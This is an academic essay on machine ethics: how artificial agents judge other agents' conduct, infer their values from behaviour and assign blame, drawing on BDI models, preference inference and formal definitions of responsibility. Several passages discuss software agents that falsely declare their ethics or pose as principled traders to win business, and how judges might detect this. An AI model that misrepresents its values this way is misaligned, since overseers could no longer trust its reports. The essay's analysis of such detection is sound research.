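The Robin Hood program represents Little John's action as a belief that Little John gave to Peter. When Robin Hood judges blind, he relies on his own beliefs that Paul is poor and Peter is rich. He must believe Peter is rich, because he desires to steal only from the rich and stealing from Peter is among the actions he desires. Cointe and colleagues then replace his beliefs with those of Little John, who believes that Paul is rich and Peter is poor. This falls slightly short of situation-aware judgment because Robin Hood keeps his own desires. Finally, they replace everything, including his desires.

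| Step | Blind | With Little John's beliefs | With all of Little John's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Paul is poor, Peter is rich | Peter is poor, Paul is rich | Peter is poor, Paul is rich |
| Evaluation | Giving to Peter is possible but Robin Hood does not desire it | Same | Depends on Little John's desires |
| Goodness | The gift is generous but not moral | The gift is generous and moral | Depends on Little John's values and rules |
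| Rightness | The gift passes only nR, while giving to Paul passes dutNR | The gift passes dutNR | Depends on Little John's principles |
| Verdict | Unethical | Ethical | The verdict of Little John's own process |

The second column does not show that Little John is right about Peter. Judged by the same beliefs, Robin Hood's gift to Paul would be a gift to a rich man and would pass only nR. If the two men have the same ethics and disagree only about who is poor, each will still find the other unethical when he judges blind.

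For the last column, Robin Hood can reproduce Little John's whole process and compare its verdict with his own. The paper does not give Little John's rules or the outcome. But if Little John chooses his actions by this process, the verdict must be that they are rightful, because he picks only from the set of rightful actions that Robin Hood is recomputing.

A verdict can also change when the judge uses the other agent's desires instead of its own. Suppose that nobody is poor and that Little John, unlike Robin Hood, has no wish to steal or to court Marian. He waits. Judging blind, Robin Hood applies his own desires and finds waiting unethical, because robbing Prince John is possible, desired and not immoral, and so satisfies a higher principle than waiting does. If he uses Little John's desires instead, no option satisfies a principle above nR, and waiting is rightful.

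The printed rule for blind judgment is cruder than the definition. It classes Little John as ethical if at least one of his recorded actions is something Robin Hood could rightfully do to the same person, so a single gift to Paul would excuse any number of thefts. It also uses Robin Hood's abilities instead of Little John's. No agent can give to itself, so if Little John's only recorded action were a gift to Robin Hood, Robin Hood would class him as unethical. In 2018 Boissier and colleagues stopped good deeds from cancelling bad ones by having the judge assess each action separately, at the time it happened.

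### Judging a physician by the medical code

A judge may also apply rules that it does not follow itself. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a person outside medicine who judges a physician by the code of medical ethics, because physicians have duties that other people do not.

Suppose a patient's brother asks for the diagnosis and the physician refuses. A bystander whose only relevant rule is that openness between relatives is good may find the refusal immoral. The bystander can instead load the medical code as the theory of the good. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) suggest in *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents* that an agent could use the code's principle of medical secrecy to decide what information to give, to whom and under what conditions. The refusal is moral by that principle. The bystander then applies its own principles, perhaps a simple one against doing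 anything a moral rule forbids, and finds the refusal rightful as well.

The code in this example belongs to the physician's role, so the example does not quite fit the category of knowing the other agent's theory of the good. A physician who privately thinks secrecy is nonsense still has a duty to maintain it. The judgment is easier as a result, because the judge can read a published code without knowing anything about the physician's mind. Boissier and colleagues suggest using such verdicts to give access to certain patient data only to agents that comply with the code.

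A code does not supply the facts, however. If a physician gives a drug because the patient's file wrongly lists no allergies, a judge that knows about the allergy but has only the code will find a breach. To understand the situation as the physician did, the judge also needs to know what the physician believed.

### The consistent villain

Prince John wants to be rich by any means. Suppose he also has a moral rule that anything that enriches him is moral, and he taxes Paul, who is poor. A fully informed judge finds the tax rightful because it is possible, the prince desires it, and it is moral by his rule. But taxing Paul is immoral by Robin Hood's own rules.

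Robin Hood could acquit the prince even without adopting the prince's principles. Once he has taken over the prince's desires and moral rule, he would approve the tax under his own top principle, perfAct, which requires only that an action be possible, desired and moral. A theory of the right with its own moral content, such as the ban on killing that Berreby and her co-authors treat as a principle, would give him some protection. The ban would still apply after he had replaced his moral rules with the prince's.

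Boissier and colleagues ask whether, if every agent strictly follows its own ethics, Little John should consider Friar Tuck an ethical agent. They chose an easy case. Tuck thinks all stealing is immoral, while Little John thinks it immoral only to steal from the poor, so whenever Tuck obeys his own rule, he also obeys Little John's. But Little John can follow his own rule and still break Tuck's by robbing the rich. Neither rule covers a tax on the poor.

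As a remedy, Boissier and colleagues propose judging the other agent's ethics as well as its conduct. A judge could have functions that measure how similar, compatible or complementary two ethics are, and could recognise when one rule is a more general version of another. They name these functions without defining them, and stress that the comparison would not label an ethics good or bad in absolute terms. Robin Hood and the prince would each learn that the other's ethics is far from his own. The comparison would not settle whether any standard has authority over both of them.

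The 2016 scheme allows a simpler repair. Its definitions tie what the judge knows to what it uses, but an agent can know another's rules without adopting them. A judge with complete knowledge of Prince John can run the process twice, first with all of the prince's knowledge and then with the prince's beliefs and desires but its own ethics. If the prince passes the first test and fails the second, the judge can conclude that he followed his own ethics but violated the judge's, even given his view of the facts. Neither run tests whether his beliefs are true. Cointe and colleagues come close to this when they have Robin Hood compare Little John's judgment of the gift with his own, but they do not say what Robin Hood should conclude if the two judgments disagree.

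### Ignorance that looks like vice

Robin Hood's blind verdict on the gift to Peter would be the same even if Little John knew that Peter was rich and was trying to buy Peter's favour. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that finds an action unethical cannot tell whether it and the agent it judges differ in their theories of the right, their theories of the good or their assessment of the situation. In its 2018 white paper, ETHICAA adds that agents have limited and differing perceptions. One agent may overlook a consequence that another takes into account, or evaluate it differently, so the same situation can be a dilemma for only one of them.

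The judge may also be mistaken. If Peter is poor, Robin Hood's judgment of "unethical" comes from his false belief that Peter is rich. Watching for longer does not correct this belief, because while he holds it, he will judge every further gift to Peter unethical too.

The model's remedy is situation-aware judgment. A judge that has access to all the inputs can also use the scheme to find the source of a disagreement, by changing one input at a time and checking whether the verdict changes. In Little John's case, replacing the beliefs is enough to change the verdict, which points to a dispute about facts. The method can fail when a disagreement has two sources. Suppose an agent gives to Peter because it believes he is a monk and has a rule that giving to monks is moral. Robin Hood's verdict changes only if he adopts both the belief and the rule, because neither affects it without the other.

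When the judge can't obtain the other agent's beliefs, it could at least report that the verdict is uncertain. The model already distinguishes an action that an agent's morals are indifferent to from one whose morality is unknown, but the program can only judge other agents ethical or unethical. A third verdict, "undetermined", would suit a judge with no belief about whether Peter is poor. It would not help Little John, because Robin Hood is confident that Peter is rich.

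Adopting the other agent's beliefs also has a drawback, because the judge then excuses careless ignorance as readily as honest error. A trading agent that never checks which companies produce nuclear power will pass a situation-aware test however many EDF shares it buys, since it does not believe that EDF is one of them.

### The shared vocabulary

All five kinds of judgment rely on the ontology that the agents share. Cointe and colleagues note that the agents can still differ in their value supports and moral rules, for instance because of social and cultural background.

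This separation of common words from individual rules can help prevent some misunderstandings. In the 2017 trading program, buying shares in a nuclear producer such as EDF goes against the value of promoting renewable energy but supports the value of fighting climate change, and both values come under "environment". If one agent adopted only the first of these value supports and another adopted only the second, both could truthfully declare that they care about the environment yet disagree about an order for EDF shares. A judge that obtained the other agent's value supports would see why they disagreed, whereas one that obtained only the word "environment" would expect them to agree.

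The names of principles are less reliable, because the ontology covers only values and valuations. In the 2016 table for the killer at the door, lying fails the doctrine of double effect and telling the truth passes it. But Cointe and colleagues write in their paper on groups that double effect selects the lie when an agent must either lie to protect someone or endanger that person by telling the truth, and considers both immoral. Two programmers following different papers could therefore build agents that are both labelled as applying double effect but give opposite answers. To avoid this confusion, the judge needs the principle as a working function as well as its name.

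The problem is harder when the judge has no word for a value. Cointe and colleagues leave systems with several ontologies to future work. ETHICAA notes that sociologists have no agreed definition of values and calls for explicit formal definitions or taxonomies that artificial intelligence can use. Another option is to write rules about actions instead of values. According to Cointe and colleagues, this avoids subjective readings of value words, which is why professions and religious communities often state their ethics this way. It works for "do not kill", but less well for the article of the French medical code that the 2016 paper cites, which tells physicians to avoid any act likely to discredit the profession, because a judge would first need a view about what discredits physicians.

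The agents must also describe the observed event in the same way. The program receives Little John's action already labelled as giving, but a transfer of money could also be a loan, a bribe or the repayment of a debt. ETHICAA compares an autonomous agent's interpretation of its sensor signals to human judgment in the classical sense of turning perceptions into concepts. It warns that a wrong interpretation can lead to catastrophic decisions. In the 2016 model, the awareness step performs this interpretation, but the Robin Hood program leaves that step out.

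### When the declared ethics is false

Cointe and colleagues suggest using fully informed judgment to check whether an agent's conduct conforms to its publicly declared ethics. This can expose hypocrisy. For example, if a fund's agent declares that it never buys shares in arms makers and then buys some, the judge can apply the declared rules and find that they do not permit the purchase. But the judge is then "fully informed" only in the sense that it has a complete set of statements, and an agent can make false statements that are consistent with its conduct.

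Cointe and colleagues say that an agent that knows another's principles can estimate how the other would judge it under a given theory of the good. A dishonest agent could use this ability to try out several theories and declare whichever one makes its conduct look best.

Neither the 2016 paper nor the 2017 article on BDI agents gives a method for detecting a false declaration. Boissier and colleagues argue that a judge should base its picture of another agent's ethics on observed behaviour, because agents cannot always communicate. This would also partly address the problem of false declarations.

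Observation helps only if the judge sees a situation in which the agent's declared ethics and its real ethics lead to different actions. Suppose the seller of EDF shares says it is selling because it objects to nuclear power, but is really a speculator reacting to a falling price. Every sale it makes while the price falls is consistent with both explanations. The judge can tell them apart only when the price starts to rise, because a speculator will then buy EDF shares and an agent that objects to nuclear power will not.

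## Working out another agent's ethics from what it does

Boissier and colleagues name three sources of disagreement: the theory of the right, the theory of the good and the reading of the situation. To explain a verdict of "unethical", a judge has to find out which of them caused the disagreement.

Suppose a fund's agent thinks that buying EDF shares in a rising market is the only rightful choice, and another trader with money to spend never buys any. The trader may have a moral rule against nuclear power that the fund's agent lacks. Or both agents may consider the purchase moral on one environmental ground and immoral on another, and differ only in the principles they use to choose. The fund's agent might first look for an action that some rule favours, while the trader first excludes any action that some rule forbids. Or the trader may have no moral objection and expect the price to fall.

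Boissier and colleagues suggest that a judge could count how often another agent's actions satisfy a given rule and, if the proportion is high, assume that the agent follows it. They also point out that if Friar Tuck never steals, he complies perfectly with both his own rule and Little John's narrower one, so Little John cannot tell from the count which rule Tuck holds. In the market simulation, judges update their records only when a trade goes through, so they have nothing to count if a trader never buys nuclear shares. To learn from that restraint, a judge has to record the chances the trader passed up and work out how likely the trader was to pass them up under each possible explanation.

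### What a refusal is worth

Call the two explanations the objector, which finds nuclear shares immoral, and the speculator, which expects their price to fall. The judge starts with no reason to favour either, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. Only a rising market can separate them, and there the objector still refuses every time. Suppose the speculator refuses only one time in five, when the rise looks so steep that it expects a reversal. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

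`P(objector | one refusal) = (0.5 × 1.0) / (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83`

After another refusal in a rising market, the figure is 0.96. This calculation assumes the two refusals are independent, which they may not be. If the speculator has read a gloomy report and will avoid EDF all week, a second refusal is almost certain after the first, so the judge should stay close to 0.83. Refusals months apart are better evidence than refusals a minute apart because they are less likely to share a cause of this kind.

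With the same numbers, a single purchase would reduce the probability that the agent is an objector to zero. That is too harsh for an agent whose principles sometimes let a strong desire override a moral rule, so a careful judge would set an objector's chance of refusing slightly below 1.

Now add a third explanation, the blocked trader. It has no moral rule about nuclear power, but its programmer has disabled purchases of EDF shares for some unrelated reason. It too refuses every time. With equal starting probabilities, the figures become:

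| Refusals in a rising market | Objector | Speculator | Blocked trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Further refusals rule out the speculator but can't separate the objector from the blocked trader, because both explanations predict every refusal with certainty. The ratio of their probabilities stays where the judge first set it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about physics, where no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. A judge that considered only the objector and the speculator would give the objector a probability of 0.96, but half of that confidence would come from leaving out the blocked trader.

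### A limit that more observation does not remove

The blocked trader might still reveal its values elsewhere, for example by buying shares in a uranium mine that its programmer forgot to list. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who has already seen everything an agent does. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent whose degree of rationality is unknown.

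They divide an agent into two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a *policy*, π, which specifies what the agent does in every state:

`p(R) = π`

The reward function R represents what the agent wants, and the planner p contains its rationality and all its biases and mistakes. In the French models, R corresponds roughly to values and desires, and p to everything that leads from them to an action.

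The observer knows the agent's policy, π, and wants to find its reward function, R. By the theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function it receives and always return π. The policy therefore rules out no reward function. If the observer goes on to act for the agent, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst loss possible.

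The usual response to such results is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that some of the shortest are absurd. Applied to the trader, their three examples are:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and returns the observed policy | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and follows a script |
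| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 otherwise | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 otherwise | It hates everything it does |

Each takes only slightly more code than the policy. A reward for doing whatever the agent does also resembles consequentialising, applied to conduct instead of to a moral theory.

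A related problem is that a sensible explanation can be reversed and still fit the agent's conduct. The trader might dislike nuclear power and act accordingly, or it might love nuclear power and reliably act against its own wishes. Both descriptions predict the same conduct and are about equally long, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

The theorem holds even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. The results about simplicity also need an assumption about the programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by assuming a "reasonable" language, one in which the absurd pairs are easy to build from any other pair. They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the explanation people would accept is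 much longer than the shortest ones. An acceptable account of a human being would have to state the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions about rationality on which people disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves.

One good objection to that conjecture is that a long explanation may still be the shortest way to generate a complicated policy, so the complexity of human values does not show that simplicity would miss them. The same argument would also seem to make simplicity useless in physics, since physicists could always replace their laws with a list of everything that happens, yet few people draw that conclusion. Neither objection rules out the reversed explanation, which is about as short as the original whatever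 the original's length. Physicists can tolerate a choice between theories with identical predictions, because either will do for making predictions, but a fund that wants to know whether the trader shares its values needs to know which explanation is correct.

The theorem concerns what can be inferred from conduct, but some artificial agents, unlike people, can also be inspected directly. A BDI agent of the French kind stores its desires, moral rules and principles separately, so anyone who can read its program can see which explanation is true. A judge who cannot read the program has to do what Armstrong and Mindermann recommend for human beings and add *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions, because people attribute preferences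 and irrationality to one another and often agree.

Later methods differ mainly in which assumption they add. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) allows behaviour to be suboptimal in any way, but learns from examples produced by agents that behave the same way as the one under study. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires a declared bound on how far each agent falls short of the best policy. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an agent that starts badly and improves. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

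*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating a systematically irrational person as merely a little erratic can work so badly that the observer would do better to keep its initial guess about what the person wants. Identifying the right type of irrationality often helped, even when the observer got its exact degree wrong. Irrational behaviour was sometimes more informative than perfectly rational behaviour because it varied more with what the person wanted.

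### Learning how agents weigh their values

Some researchers assume that agents act on their values reasonably well and try to infer those values in a form that people can read. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how people learn to trade off one person's interests against another's. The model uses a recursive calculus of utilities to represent how much weight a person gives to the welfare of others, so one person's utility can include another's, which can include a third's. It uses Bayesian inference at several levels to infer these weights, and the more general principles behind them, from people's actions and judgments. Learners revise their own moral theory according to *meta-values*, which favor bringing it closer to other people's values and making it consistent with the learner's own attitudes.

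The general principles let a learner extend a few observations to new people and situations. A judge that saw a trader give up profit for its owner's neighbours could infer how the trader would probably treat strangers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) draws on the same approach to learn from human moral judgments for use in autonomous vehicles.

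*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model with named values. A *grounding* scores how well each option serves each value, and a *value system* combines those scores using an agent's own weights. In the paper's example, a short route through a congested city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway although it is less efficient.

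The example also shows how little an observer can learn from one choice. If the two weights add up to 1, any driver who gives efficiency a weight below about 0.73 will take the motorway. An observer who concluded that this driver cares more about sustainability would be wrong. The observer would need to see choices between other pairs of routes to narrow the range of possible weights.

The group tested the method on simulated firefighters and drivers. The groundings it learned ranked pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98 per cent of the time for the firefighters and every time for the drivers. But to recover the agents' weights, the program used their complete policies instead of a sample of their behaviour, and the method assumes that agents choose rationally according to their values. The observer therefore has the perfect knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann allow, plus the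 assumption about rationality that they say an observer needs.

### A test on train passengers

In an earlier study from the same research group, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used real people's choices. They assume that a society shares one grounding but contains several groups with different weights. Their program searches for the groups, weights and grounding together. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best match that person's choices, adjusts the weights to fit the members, and repeats. It also tries random changes to avoid settling on a poor solution.

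The data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each stated a preference between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and *headway*, the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28 per cent of cases where a route was better on only one of the two, this definition did not constrain how the program scored comfort.

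The program matched 80.7 per cent of an average traveller's choices when it used a single value system for everybody, and 84.5 per cent when it used three groups. Both figures are averages over ten runs.

| Group | Travellers | Time weight | Cost weight | Comfort weight | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
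| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Information the program had not used gives some support to the groups. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but 9 per cent of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were about twice as common in the cost group as overall. Even the two most similar value systems disagreed on more than 40 per cent of the choices.

The comfort result is less convincing. When the program had to use one value system, it gave comfort almost all the weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it exploited the 28 per cent of cases in which they had left comfort undefined. If so, the "comfort" score may reflect other reasons for those choices, and passengers in the largest group might not care about comfort in the ordinary sense. The program also perfectly reproduced the definitions of the three values, but the researchers wrote those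 definitions, so this does not show that the travellers shared them.

The method can detect only one of the three sources of disagreement, the weights travellers give to their values. It assumes that all travellers mean the same thing by each value and see the same facts about each route, so it attributes every remaining difference to weights. A traveller who avoids a cheap train because they wrongly believe it is always late will look like someone who does not care about money. The group's later work, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), acknowledges that agents can understand a value differently, but keeps a shared grounding because without one there is no common basis for comparing their value systems.

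### Asking, and when to believe the answer

The researchers learned the Swiss travellers' preferences through a survey. Asking an agent can reveal things that its conduct doesn't show. For example, a trader can report that it expects a price to fall or that its programmer has blocked a purchase, and it can answer questions about markets that have never occurred.

Asking and observing work well together when the other agent is cooperative. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns a task from a person's demonstrations, which may neglect some of the task's features. The robot then asks for new demonstrations that attend to those features. It assumes that the person wants the same thing throughout, but treats the first demonstrations as weak evidence about the neglected features and the later ones as strong evidence. A judge could likewise ask the trader about a rising market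 instead of waiting for one.

A trader that wants the judge's business has a reason to lie. Suppose 90% of objectors say they oppose nuclear power, and 60% of speculators say the same because clients like to hear it. If the judge initially considers the two types equally likely, the statement raises its confidence that the trader is an objector from 0.50 to only 0.60, whereas one refusal in a rising market raised it to 0.83. If speculators made the statement as often as objectors, it would not change the judge's confidence.

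A declaration is more useful if the trader makes it before the trades and states it precisely enough to be wrong. A general commitment to the environment is too vague for that, but a single purchase can falsify "We never buy shares in a company that runs nuclear power stations, at any price". Keeping such a promise also costs the trader money whenever the market rises, so a long record of expensive refusals is hard to explain as a pretence, though a good reputation may earn the trader more than the refusals cost. A trader who is pretending might also buy the shares through another account. The judge therefore learns most from refusals that the trader did not expect anyone to notice.

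An auditor with access to the trader's specification could use the verification method from the ETHICAA project to prove that the trader never breaks its declared rule, without revealing the rest of its strategy to competitors. The auditor could also see whether the program contains a moral rule or only a block, which the judge could not learn from any number of refusals. The judge would still have to trust the auditor and check that the certified program was the one placing the orders.

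The trader could also put down a deposit that it loses if it buys nuclear shares. This makes the promise more reliable but the trader's values harder to infer, because a speculator would also have a reason to keep the promise. If the deposit raises a speculator's chance of refusing to buy from 0.2 to 0.9, a refusal in a rising market raises the judge's probability that the trader is not a speculator only from 0.50 to 0.53.

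## From a wrong act to a blameworthy agent

A judge that catches the trader buying nuclear shares can conclude that the purchase was wrong by the trader's own declared rule. But the trader may not be to blame, because it may have an excuse. For instance, its data supplier might have listed EDF as a wind-power company.

A person can do something wrong without being fully to blame for it. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with a heart condition, who dies of a side effect. Given the facts, prescribing it was wrong, but neither the patient's file nor the medical literature gave any warning, so the doctor is not to blame. Or suppose a witness in a murder trial lies because a gang has threatened to kill her children. The lie is wrong, since it may send an innocent man to prison, but few people would blame her as much as a witness who lied for money.

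The French models handle both cases poorly because they evaluate acts and don't separately evaluate the agent. A blind judge condemns the prescription, while a situation-aware judge finds it rightful and so has no wrong to excuse. A judge whose first principle is to avoid whatever a moral rule forbids reaches the same verdict on both witnesses.

In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) distinguish three senses of "responsible". An agent is *causally* responsible for an outcome if its actions contributed to that outcome, *agentively* responsible if it also knew that they could or would, and *morally* responsible if it merits praise or blame. They believe that moral responsibility requires agentive responsibility and something more, but they leave moral responsibility undefined because philosophers disagree so widely about the criteria. The doctor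 is only causally responsible. The witness knew what her lie could do, so her excuse must be something other than ignorance.

### Blame as a number

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a definition that covers both excuses. It compares what the agent did, *a*, with an alternative, *a′*, and asks how much more likely *a* made the bad outcome, φ, according to beliefs held before acting:

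`δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))`

It then discounts the result by the extra cost of the alternative:

`blame = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N`

Here c is the cost of an action to the agent, which may be money, effort, distress or death. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and it sets how much cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest score among them.

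Suppose a trading agent has to sell a large block of shares. It believes that selling everything at once has a 0.9 chance of crashing the price, and that selling in small lots would reduce the chance to 0.1 but cost 2 more in fees. N is 10. The agent sells everything at once.

`δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8`

`blame = 0.8 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.64`

If the agent had believed a crash was equally likely whether or not it sold, δ and the blame would both be 0, even if the sale did cause the crash. The doctor is excused for this reason. The witness is excused because the alternative had a high cost. If a threat raised the extra cost of the safer option from 2 to 9.5, the trader's blame would fall to 0.04. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

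The discount depends heavily on N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. With the original cost of 2, the trader's blame is 0.27 if N is 3 and 0.78 if N is 100. Whoever sets N makes a moral decision about how much an agent should give up to spare others.

The judge also has to decide whose probabilities to use. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely. A lazy doctor may believe that a drug is safe because he never read the leaflet that warned against it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not excuse either. They let the judge replace the agent's probabilities with the ones it should have had, such as those the doctor would have held if he had read the leaflet. This deals with careless ignorance, which situation-aware judgment excuses too readily. But they concede that people will disagree widely about what a reasonable person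 would believe.

The score applies to one outcome at a time. In one of their examples, six people die if the agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five still die, but the sixth has only a 0.2 chance of dying. An agent that does nothing gets a blame score of 0 for the five deaths. Its score for the sixth is 0.8 if pulling the lever has no downside.

In their account, intention is a separate part of moral responsibility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome. Someone who diverts a trolley to save five people would still have diverted it if the man on the side track had been sure to survive, so they do not intend his death. Someone who diverts it only to kill him would not have, so they do intend it. The event-calculus programs could not distinguish these two cases. A judge using the new definition can, but only if it knows what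 the agent wants.

Measuring blameworthiness separately from intention can give an awkward result. In one example, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0, even though he meant to kill Smith and did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody could be that certain about Black in real life. Most people would still blame Jones, but a judge that used only the degree of blameworthiness would acquit him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not say how to combine blameworthiness with intention, because they think it is unclear how people do it.

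### Inferring excuses from orders and replies

A judge rarely knows another agent's probabilities and costs, but it may have overheard a conversation. Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, built a model that uses such evidence. They wanted virtual characters in an army training simulator to assign blame as people do, so they based the model on attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. The model assesses who caused the outcome, who foresaw it, who intended it and who was coerced.

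In one training run, a student played a lieutenant and the computer played his sergeant. The model draws conclusions from each step of their exchange:

1. The lieutenant orders the sergeant to send two squads to help another unit. An order shows that the speaker intends the action, and it puts a subordinate under an obligation.
2. The sergeant objects that this would split their forces. Both of them now know the consequence.
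3. The sergeant suggests sending one squad. Both now know that there is an alternative, and the sergeant evidently does not intend the original plan.
4. The lieutenant repeats the order. He knew about the alternative, so he does not intend it.
5. The sergeant obeys under protest. Accepting an obligation to do something one did not intend is evidence of coercion.

The model combines these conclusions with a stored plan, which lists each action's preconditions and effects, who performs it and who has authority over it. If a superior orders an action that the subordinate can carry out in several ways, the subordinate is coerced only into the effects that all those ways have in common.

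The program first assigns responsibility to whoever performed the action, in this case the squad leader who moved the squads. If someone coerced that agent into the outcome, the program shifts responsibility to the coercer and repeats the check. Here, responsibility passes from the squad leader to the sergeant and then to the lieutenant, whom nobody coerced. The degree of responsibility is high if the responsible agent intended the outcome, low if the agent clearly did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear. The program multiplies this degree by how bad the outcome was to get the intensity of blame.

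The model assigns the lieutenant a high degree of blame because it infers that he intended to split his forces. It bases this on his choice to send two squads rather than one, because the split distinguishes those options in the stored plan. The inference is doubtful. A lieutenant who wanted to send stronger help would have given the same order even if his unit could somehow have stayed whole, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test he did not intend the split.

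Mao and Gratch tested the model on a story about a company whose new programme harms the environment. They wrote four versions, and 30 people read each one. The participants answered yes-or-no questions about what the characters knew, wanted, intended or had to do. The model's answers agreed with theirs fairly well. The average kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.732. The participants also scored each character's blame from 1 to 6.

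| Version | Chairman | Vice-president |
|---|---|---|
| Neither foresees the harm | 3.00 | 3.73 |
| The vice-president warns of the harm and the chairman orders the programme | 5.63 | 3.77 |
| The vice-president also prefers a harmless alternative, but the chairman insists | 5.63 | 3.23 |
| The chairman lets the vice-president choose the programme | 4.13 | 5.20 |

Coercion and freedom of choice moved the scores in the direction the model predicts. Its rules for degrees of responsibility predict the scores less well. In the second version, they would give the chairman a low degree because he wanted only profit and the harm was a side effect. Twenty of the thirty participants agreed that he did not intend the harm. But the average score was 5.63, so those twenty must have given him at least 5.4 on average, even if the other ten all gave him 6. They seem to have blamed him for going ahead when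 he knew what would happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score captures this, since it depends on what the agent expected rather than what it intended. But their score would be 0 for executives who had no reason to expect harm, and the participants still gave two such executives averages of 3.00 and 3.73. Perhaps they thought these executives should have investigated further.

In a second experiment, 27 people judged a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom had live bullets. None of the marksmen knew which. When the story had no commander, 19 people blamed all ten. The model gives the same result, because the other nine also tried to kill. When a commander ordered the shooting, most people blamed only the commander, as the model predicts. When each marksman could choose between live bullets and blanks, people were divided between blaming those who chose live bullets and blaming the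 commander as well. The model assigns blame only to the marksmen.

The model matched people's judgments better than three rivals: one that always blamed the direct cause, one that always blamed the highest authority, and one that used an earlier definition by Chockler and Halpern. But the samples were small and came from staff and graduate students at one American university. Agreement with people is also the wrong test for a judge that is supposed to be fair, because people judge others with well-known biases. Mao and Gratch present their model as a description of how people assign blame, and they class Chockler and Halpern's as an account of how people should assign it.

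Similar criteria are still in use. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tells annotators to rate an agent's responsibility as none, low, medium or high, considering whether the agent contributed to the outcome, could have acted otherwise, had relevant knowledge or control, and had a relevant role or duty.

### Excuses without probabilities

A judge needs no numbers to test the excuse that an agent could not have prevented an outcome. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines responsibility using a logic of events over time. An agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if its choice guaranteed the outcome whatever anyone else did. It is *passively* responsible if the outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it with everyone else's choices held fixed.

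De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a robot that looks after a plant. The robot does not water it, no rain falls, and the plant dies. The robot is passively responsible, but its excuse could be that it did not know whether it would rain. To test this excuse, they ask whether another strategy would have saved the plant in every case where the actual strategy would have, and also in the case that occurred. If so, the robot's passive responsibility is *inexcusable*. Suppose that the robot has one chance to water the plant. If extra water never hurts, watering is the better strategy and the robot has no excuse. If watering and rain together would drown the plant, watering is better only when it stays dry, so the robot has an excuse.

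*Influence and Responsibility* (Lorini and Sartor, 2015) defines a responsibility that an agent bears for causing another agent to commit a violation. This would apply to the gang that threatened the witness.

### When everyone has an excuse

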